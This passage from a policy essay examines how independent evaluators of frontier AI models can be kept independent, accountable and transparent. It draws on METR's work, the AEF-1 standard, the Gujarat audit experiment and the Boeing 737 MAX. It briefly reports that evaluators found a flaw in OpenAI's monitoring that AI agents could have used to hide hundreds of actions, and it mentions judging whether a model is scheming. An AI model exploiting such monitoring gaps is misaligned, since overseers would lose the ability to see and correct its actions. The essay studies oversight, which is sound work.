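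Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 30%, and needs enough evidence for that too. Jeffrey could answer that she need not accept that hypothesis, since 30% just expresses how confident she is. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Douglas's point, because the scientist had to classify the slides before she had a probability to report.

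An evaluator can partly deal with this by publishing the result under each reasonable choice. METR did so for Sol, so readers can see how much the result depends on the treatment of cheating. This becomes impractical when there are many choices, because ten decisions with two options each produce 1,024 results. Someone has to select the few that matter, and their values may affect the selection. Even so, outsiders can challenge a published choice much more easily than one left unstated in a verdict of "safe".

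### When the probabilities are disputed

Jeffrey's reply works best when experts can calculate a probability from a record of past cases, as they could in the example of 1,000 models. With real models, nobody knows how many are dangerous. Suppose two evaluators agree on the test's error rates, but one believes that 50 in every 1,000 models are dangerous and the other believes that only 5 are. When the test flags a model, the first evaluator puts the probability that it is dangerous at 30%, and the second puts it at about 4%. If L is ten times B, the threshold for blocking a model is 9%, so the first evaluator would block it and the second would release it.

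Actual experts disagree far more widely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The article calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier even among people who fear AI, most of whom expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away. Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. These predictions concern different events and aren't directly comparable, but they plainly don't come from a shared body of statistics.

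Averaging experts' risk estimates doesn't settle their disagreement, because whoever chooses the type of average can decide whether a model is released. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe at 5%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the legislature has decided that L is 100 times B. The threshold is then just under 1%. The ordinary average of the two estimates is 2.55%, so the official should block the model. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.7%, so the official should release it. Statisticians use both methods, and the geometric mean is more natural if what matters is how many times larger one estimate is than the other.

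So experts can't always give a single probability without making contestable choices. This seriously limits Jeffrey's reply, but it doesn't entitle evaluators to make the final decision, which still depends on B and L. The experts who say 5% and 0.1% can explain why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. If they disagree because they make different assumptions about how many models are dangerous, for example, more cybersecurity tests of this model may do little to narrow the gap.

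If the two estimates still differ, a rule of acting on the more worrying one protects the public better against an overlooked danger, but it gives one pessimistic evaluator a great deal of power. A legislature could limit that power by having the regulator hold the model for a fixed period while a third evaluator tries to reproduce the result, though this helps only if that evaluator can learn something useful in the time.

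The legislature would also have to set the threshold. Under the formula, a rule that blocks any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a specified catastrophe makes L equal to 99 times B, so it treats releasing one dangerous model as being as bad as blocking 99 safe ones. Legislators may find that ratio far too low for a virus that could kill a million people and far too high for a computer failure that closes shops for a day, in which case they would need a different threshold for each.

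## How evaluators can be kept independent and answerable

An evaluator choosing between two reasonable ways of scoring a test may favour the one that suits whoever she depends on. She may depend on a developer for income, for access to its next model, or for a future job. She may also see AI much as the developer's staff do, and so favour the developer without being pressured. Each kind of dependence needs its own remedy. If a charity pays her salary, she no longer needs the developer's fees, but the developer can still deny her access to its next model.

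### Money

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. According to Huo, METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, though the companies let it use their models without paying for all the computing power. METR admits that this free use, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

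Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. A consultancy such as Accenture normally earns its fees from its clients, and Accenture has a further reason to please Anthropic because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. Huo notes that neither company's press release on the embedded evaluators addressed this conflict of interest.

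Financial auditing has dealt with the same problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. A comparable rule for AI would make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and promoting Anthropic's products.

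Charitable funding can also create conflicts of interest, because donors may own shares in AI companies. In September, Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed that METR ultimately relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder with a stake in Anthropic. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without verifying it. Bass says the money reaches METR through Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures and its close partner, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

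Forbes, as cited by Protos, reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved an Anthropic stake of no more than 0.8% of the company into a nonprofit vehicle. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, the stake would be worth at most about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

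Even if Bass has traced the money correctly, that doesn't show the money influenced any report, and METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reporting. But a foundation with $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares would lose $77 million if the company's value fell by 1%, which is more than METR raised in those six months. Readers of METR's reports should be able to find out whether any of its large donors has a holding like that.

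The same question arises for Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR and has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public.

### Access

Developers decide which evaluators to admit and how long to give them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how the Forum's member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to judge when an assessment is appropriate.

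SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model shows how little time an evaluator may get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the model's public release, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it received only four. The evaluators' AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

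An evaluator who wants to test a company's next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. The company does not need to threaten anyone, because everyone knows it chooses who tests its models. METR can face this problem even if it refuses a developer's money.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says an evaluator's independence depends on who controls its computing power, data, funding and access to models, as well as on its own conduct. The paper examines Kenya's part in an international exercise to test AI agents. Kenya got its access through the exercise, and the public record doesn't show how long the access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends that each participant in such exercises get direct access under written terms that last several years. Under similar terms, a team of embedded evaluators with three years of guaranteed access could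 publish a damaging report in the first year and still test the next model.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree in writing on access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection. It acknowledges that an evaluator may need kinds of access that nobody foresaw, and warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment, or at least trust in it. A contract should therefore name someone who does not work for the developer to settle disputes over access.

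### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees to tell them what to look for, and those employees can lose their jobs. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups on October 8, 2026. OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who had been METR's contact at OpenAI. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

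Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that staff would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

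OpenAI's account is much shorter. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was.

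The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a sensible secrecy rule and enforce it more strictly against people whose warnings it dislikes. In either case, the dismissals can harm evaluation, because employees who don't know which conversation with METR broke the rule will probably say less in all of them.

OpenAI could reduce this harm by publishing its rules on what staff may tell evaluators and by letting an independent board member review any dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator. The open letter's condition on retaliation covers evaluators but not the developer's own staff. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers inside the company. Legislators would have to extend that protection to cover employees who talk to an outside evaluator.

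### Careers

Most people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have worked for a frontier company or could get a job at one. Beth Barnes, who formed METR in 2022, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. She has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

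Developers can pay much more than many of their critics earn. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) puts the median salaries of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics between $80,000 and $124,000. An entry-level "research economist" at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. Hashim thinks access to the newest models may tempt experts even more than money.

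An evaluator's possible future job is usually more worrying than her past one. A prospective employer can reward her for a kind report with a salary, but a former employer can't easily reward her unless she still owns its shares. Her experience there may also help her notice what an outsider would miss. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety, told Huo that evaluators need expertise, and that people with expertise will probably have encountered those they assess before. A ban on hiring anyone who has ever worked for a developer would therefore exclude many of the best evaluators, but hardly anyone would be ruled out if evaluators were only forbidden to negotiate for a job with the company they are assessing.

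### A shared outlook

An evaluator with a secure salary, guaranteed access and no interest in changing jobs can still think like the people she is assessing. METR disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. It also said that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that such ties exist throughout the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. Many of them, he writes, grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and donates heavily to work on AI risk. Some people have also had roles at several organisations. For example, one METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, advised Transluce when it was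 starting out.

Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the AI companies are BP and Shell, and that their investors fund a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", which supports an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would consider that evaluator independent. He then turns to the test in METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less.

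This is a fair test, but its result depends on the tie. A reasonable outsider might well discount a report by someone seeking a job at the company. A board member's past role advising another evaluator mainly shows that the field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told Huo that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

The oil comparison also leaves out that many effective altruists donate to work on AI because they fear it, so their money may push evaluators towards alarm as easily as towards leniency. A rule against developers' fees does nothing about either bias. Recruiting from several fields would help with both, as long as the newcomers get to design and interpret tests. The Forum attracts some people with other views, such as Arvind Narayanan, who signed its letter, but signing a letter involves much less than designing or interpreting tests.

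### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators largely wrote their own rules in AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The citation in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among the standard's authors. They work for Transluce, METR and SecureBio. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and AEF-1 dates from December 4, 2025.

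AEF-1 contains conditions and a checklist in which evaluators report how far they met them. Two conditions deal with independence:

- **Control (section 2.2).** The developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Conflicts of interest (section 2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation. The questions cover equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator. They also ask whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

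Section 2.2 prohibits an arrangement, whereas section 2.4 only requires the evaluator to disclose one. Disclosure is still useful. For example, the public knows that SecureBio had four days with Astra because SecureBio published its answers to the checklist.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

After Bak-Coleman published his first article, people involved with the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. This did not reassure him, and in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) he complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages without discussing the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

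His first criticism is that the employment question covers only the present. An evaluator who left OpenAI last month, or who has a job offer from OpenAI, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

In one of Bak-Coleman's three examples, an evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. That answer was accurate, which supports his point about the question. But he cites METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required.

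The second example is Tom Cunningham, an economist who moved from OpenAI to METR and later received credit on a METR report that assessed OpenAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) confirms that he left OpenAI in September 2025. METR published the report in May 2026, well within 48 months of his departure. In his farewell message, Cunningham complained of tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an informal promotional entity for OpenAI, so he was not obviously biased in the company's favor. Readers might still want to know about his former job, because a grievance can also bias an evaluator.

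In the third example, a researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the documentation for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. If Bak-Coleman's account is correct, a look-back question would have prompted a disclosure.

His second criticism is that Section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under assessment but not by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The AI Evaluator Forum partly addressed this in a later letter, which said that no frontier company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, though that wording could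 still allow a minority stake.

Medicine has a stricter rule that might suit such cases. The two American heart associations that Bak-Coleman cites treat a panel member's tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant. The member may join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations the tie affects.

He also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require an evaluator's donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies, and is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In his hypothetical example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and uses their father's charitable money to start an organisation that evaluates it. None of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would reveal this.

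The Forum could quickly fix most of these problems by asking about the past four years, pending job offers, close relatives' shares and the holdings of any donor who provides a large part of the budget. For a few conflicts, disclosure isn't enough. American federal employees may not work on a matter that affects the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with, and evaluators could adopt the same rule.

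Bak-Coleman's last criticism is harder to answer. He argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the way the prospect of future access can be used to influence current evaluations. No questionnaire could, because every evaluator who hopes to work again wants that access, and readers learn nothing new from seeing this disclosed every time. The remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

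### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested that remedy on factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect the plant to hire someone else.

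The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules, while the rest kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

1. Plants no longer chose their auditors. The experiment assigned them at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not pay more for a good result or less for a bad one.
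3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that about 59% did.

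The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's pollution was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that their incentives, rather than their characters, had produced most of the false readings.

The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how much emissions varied between plants. The average effect was modest, but the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat made random assignment part of its regular audit rules in 2015.

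The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It would be risky for a government to copy only the cheapest one.

### Random assignment for AI evaluators

An AI evaluator who wants to be invited back is in much the same position as a Gujarati auditor who wanted another contract. METR refused payment, but Anthropic still chose METR, so the arrangement matched only part of the Gujarat reform. To match the rest, a public authority would assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a fund that every frontier developer paid into.

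There are far fewer AI evaluators than there were auditors in Gujarat, and they aren't interchangeable. A biosecurity group can't take over a study of a model's internal workings, so the authority would have to draw lots separately for each kind of risk. For some kinds, only two or three teams might qualify, but even a draw between two teams would stop the developer from rewarding the more lenient one.

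Embedded evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, so a new draw for every model would waste much of what they had learned. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, which can reduce the bias that comes with familiarity. A two-year assignment followed by a new draw would give a team time to become useful and leave it with nothing to gain from pleasing the company.

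Repeat checks would also need adjusting, because frontier developers release few models. If an independent team repeats a random 20% of all evaluations, an evaluator who falsifies ten results has an 89% chance of facing at least one check. If she carries out only two evaluations a year and falsifies both, the chance falls to 36%. The authority should therefore repeat a much larger share of evaluations, perhaps half.

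A second team can easily repeat a test if the developer keeps the same version of the model and the evaluator keeps her records. A judgment is harder to repeat, because two evaluators can read the same model's reasoning and reasonably disagree about whether it is scheming. Paying evaluators for accuracy would work for tests but not for judgments like this one, because nobody would know the right answer.

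The Gujarati plants also had a stronger reason to care about an honest audit than AI developers do, because the state regulator received the reports and could punish heavy polluters, even by closing their plants. Honest reports on AI models would probably achieve less without a public authority that could act on them.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aviation shows the risk of letting a manufacturer choose its own checkers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this work at the company.

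The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two airliners. The pilots could not recover, and the crashes killed 346 people.

In 2020, an investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and considered the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded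 said they had perceived undue pressure.

A developer's own safety staff are the closest equivalent in AI to the Boeing employees who certified their company's aircraft. A law that let those staff certify the developer's models would recreate the arrangement at Boeing, however conscientious they were. A member of METR's team at Anthropic is better placed to judge independently, since Anthropic can't dismiss or promote her.

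The more useful lesson for evaluators is that knowledge of a problem can stay inside a company, as it did when people at Boeing knew about the slow reaction in the simulator. OpenAI's limits on whom Apollo may talk to could also keep information from getting out. The FRONTIER Act's simultaneous reports to the government and the developer would help, but evaluators also need a private way to hear from employees.

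In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it at large aircraft manufacturers, and set penalties for companies whose managers interfere with their work. Both rules would suit AI. But Congress kept the delegation because the FAA still needs the manufacturers' expertise. An AI regulator would also have to rely on outsiders for much of its testing, and would need enough experts of its own to notice when the outsiders' reports were missing something.

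### To whom evaluators should answer

METR's president, Chris Painter, has said that the organisation is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", Business Standard reports. But members of the public have no way to penalise METR if it makes a mistake. Its donors can stop giving and developers can stop inviting it to evaluate their models, so in practice it has most to fear from them.

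Making evaluators more accountable can make them less independent, because anyone who can punish an evaluator can influence her. A legislature can reduce this danger by dividing the power to punish and specifying the grounds for it. For example, a public authority could remove an evaluator who sold a developer's secrets or hid a job offer, but not one whose findings the authority disliked. The developer could ask for her removal but not order it. The evaluator should get written reasons and a hearing.

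Evaluators can legitimately be held to account for their security. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A developer that gives an evaluator access to its internal systems can reasonably expect someone to check the evaluator's security.

Registering evaluators lets a regulator enforce standing rules without waiting for a scandal. The FRONTIER Act would do this by licensing evaluators, and state registers of auditors could do it on a smaller scale. The regulator would have to define who qualifies. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on that question and on evaluators' independence.

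Liability has limits as a way to hold evaluators answerable. If a model that an evaluator had cleared caused $1 billion in damage, METR's entire $71 million would cover about 7% of it. The threat of lawsuits could also discourage honest warnings, because a developer that loses a launch has a large and obvious loss to sue over. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore calls for contracts to include a safe harbour, which protects evaluators from legal action if they keep to the agreed terms. Legislators should protect evaluators who make honest mistakes but let courts punish those who invent results or don't run the tests they describe.

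An appeal can correct a particular finding without punishing the evaluator. Developers will use it when an evaluator raises a false alarm. If only developers can appeal, reviewers will overturn alarms but never hear about missed dangers, which gives evaluators a reason not to report dangers. The developer's employees and other evaluators should also be able to ask for a new test when they think a report is too reassuring.

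Other evaluators can often judge an evaluator's work better than a court, because they know which tests are easy to get wrong. But they may be too lenient with colleagues they hope to work with, or have the same blind spots as those colleagues. The authority should choose reviewers at random where it can, include someone from outside the field, and publish the reviewers' corrections.

The table below describes how these mechanisms could work if a public authority, and not the developer, assigned evaluators.

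| Mechanism | To whom the evaluator answers | For what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The public authority that assigns evaluators | Her skills, conflicts of interest and record | No new assignments |
| Removal | The same authority, after a hearing | Leaking secrets, hiding a conflict or falsifying a result | Loss of the current assignment |
| Registration | The regulator that keeps the register | Meeting standing rules on competence, independence and security | Suspension or loss of the right to evaluate |
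| Liability | A court | Dishonest or grossly careless work that causes harm | Damages, within limits set by law |
| Appeal | An independent reviewer, at the request of the developer, its staff or another evaluator | A false alarm or a missed danger in a particular report | A new test, or correction of the report |
| Review by other evaluators | The team that repeats or examines the work | Accuracy, methods and records | A published correction and, in serious cases, referral to the regulator |

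## What evaluators owe the public, and what they have been able to publish

Others can correct an evaluator's mistakes, through an appeal or a repeat test, only if they know what she did. Readers also can't allow for a conflict of interest unless she discloses it. But developers give evaluators access on condition of confidentiality, so an evaluator may owe the public an explanation of facts that she has agreed to keep secret.

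### Reasons to publish

People exposed to a risk have a claim to know about it. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though nobody asked them whether the company should release the model. Unless they know what evaluators found, they can't sensibly object to the next release or vote for someone who would stop it.

A developer also benefits when it can say that outside experts have tested its model. It is using the experts' reputation to reassure people, and those people should be able to find out whether the experts were satisfied with the results.

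Publication also gives outsiders something to examine. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued in 2025 that transparency was the only viable check on AI companies while no binding rules existed. It cited Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell whether there had been any. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require some disclosure, but they rely mostly on developers' own accounts.

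Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to practise "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much as they can of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could use the evidence to decide difficult scientific questions for themselves instead of relying on METR's judgment.

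Cotra expects companies to benefit too, because they could learn about competitors' safety methods in enough detail to try them. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for companies to share this information privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development than a company's staff, could join the debate about safety standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had been thorough or just friendly to the company.

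She thinks companies' current safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. An evaluator who only confirmed them would add little, so she wants evaluators to investigate open questions and produce new evidence. She admits they can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, had an appendix on its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

### Reasons to withhold

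Some findings would help attackers get past a safeguard if evaluators published them before it was repaired. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, they found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. The danger of publishing such details ends once the flaw is repaired, so it justifies a delay but not permanent secrecy.

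Privacy is another good reason. Customers' conversations with a model can contain medical or financial details, and an employee who criticises her team may be easy to identify even if the evaluator leaves out her name. Evaluators need some privacy too, because a developer that sees their test questions could train its next model to answer them. The paper *Position* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests during external evaluations.

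Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A company that has spent heavily on a training method can reasonably object if an evaluator passes it to a competitor. Evaluators therefore have to guard what they learn, and METR (2026) describes its precautions, including security tests and audits at least once a year. But outsiders may need the same information to judge a risk. If a new training method makes a model harder to control, the company has good grounds for keeping the method secret but almost none for hiding that the model is harder to control.

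The last reason is public safety. Evidence about how one company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same, which could lead to dangerous models sooner. This conflicts with Cotra's hope that companies will learn from one another, because a competitor might use a detailed account of how AI agents do research either to supervise its own agents better or to get more research out of them.

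### What to disclose, to whom and when

On October 14, 2026, METR published its approach to risk assessment. According to Reuters, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In its November reports, METR cites this approach as the basis for its right to disclose whether the developer redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

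These demands are a good start, but they omit several things a reader needs. The fuller duty below assumes that a public authority exists to receive the confidential material.

| Item | To the public | To the public authority and the company's board | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The questions, the exclusions and who chose them | The reasons for each exclusion | Before work starts, and after any change |
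| Access | The kinds of models, records and staff the evaluator saw, for how long, and what the developer refused | The full list of requests and refusals | Refusals as they happen; the rest with the report |
| Methods | How the evaluator chose and scored the tests | To the authority, everything a second team needs to repeat them | With the report |
| Findings | The conclusions and as much evidence as is safe | The full report | To both at once; to the public before the release, or by a fixed date |
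| Uncertainty | Ranges, and results under other reasonable methods | The same, with calculations from confidential data | With the findings |
| Dissent | What the evaluators disagreed about and how they divided | Any written dissent | With the findings |
| Conflicts | Payments, shares, job talks and large donors' holdings | Personal details that bear on a conflict | Before work starts, and after any change |
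| Redactions | The subject and importance of each, and whether the evaluator thinks it justified | The unredacted text | With the report, and a date for reviewing each redaction |

An evaluator's report has to state its scope first, because readers who don't know what the evaluator set out to study can't tell whether the developer dropped a subject halfway through. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, the interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed beforehand but excluded particularly sensitive topics. A reader who knows this won't treat METR's silence on those topics as reassurance.

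Counting days or documents can make access look better than it was, because the count leaves out when evaluators received the material. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had noticed gaps.

The public should get a report before the release it concerns, if the evaluator can finish in time. Anthropic published its August risk report, which covers the period to July 15, on August 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published its reviews of two sections 67 and 83 days later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October.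 By the time METR published its verdict on the July models, Anthropic had finished training two more.

An evaluator who finds an imminent danger should tell the authority at once, as the proposed 72-hour duty would require, rather than wait for the full report. The evaluator should warn the board at the same time, because directors can delay a launch while officials are still reviewing the warning. The evidence should be published after the danger has passed.

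A board can also ask for an evaluation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway. If a trust or a board commissions a review, it should publish the terms. Otherwise, the company could commission several reviews and mention only the favourable ones.

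A joint report can easily leave out dissent. Suppose four evaluators put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a fifth, who knows the most about the relevant safeguard, puts it at 5%. A report that gave only the majority's view would omit the estimate a regulator most needs to investigate. The fifth evaluator could stay anonymous in the public version if she feared for her future access or career.

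### From the 2023 pilots to embedded evaluation

Non-disclosure agreements kept the findings of METR's 2023 pilots from the public. Because METR couldn't have published bad findings, its silence was not evidence that the findings were good.

OpenAI still reviewed METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before publication, but METR could describe the redactions. Sato, a METR employee, listed them in an online discussion: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought such a review was reasonable for a publication that did not claim to be robust formal oversight.

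In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot risk report, which let METR compare them and comment on the company's redactions. For readers who will never see the full version, such comments are often more helpful than another summary of the public one.

METR did less of this when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report. It tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. It still published an unfavourable verdict in May. METR (2026) objected that a staff survey gave readers little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A reader can assess most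 of these criticisms without seeing the survey.

The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, extended the method to four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control over that report.

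The pilot also had a "silent exit" option. The effect of such an option depends on when a company can use it and what METR may say afterwards. Suppose six companies join an exercise and two get alarming private reports. If those two can withdraw without anyone announcing that they took part, the public sees four fairly reassuring results and has no reason to suspect there were others. An exit before testing starts does much less damage. METR could prevent the problem by publishing the list of participants at the start, or at least by reporting later how many withdrew.

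Publication terms did not improve with every project. For the test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page private report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, a restriction that CNA describes as a departure from some earlier evaluations. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

Anthropic's newer terms are much better for METR's embedded team, because the company can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Evaluators in the middle tier have similar publication rights, but those in the lowest tier still need the company's approval to publish.

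| Work | Control over publication | What the developer could remove | What the evaluator could say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2023 pilots | METR had no right to share its findings | Everything | Nothing about the withheld findings |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | They could not independently disclose redactions |
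| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication | Any part | METR reported that Anthropic had removed nothing |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace, November 2026 | METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Whether the redactions were justified |
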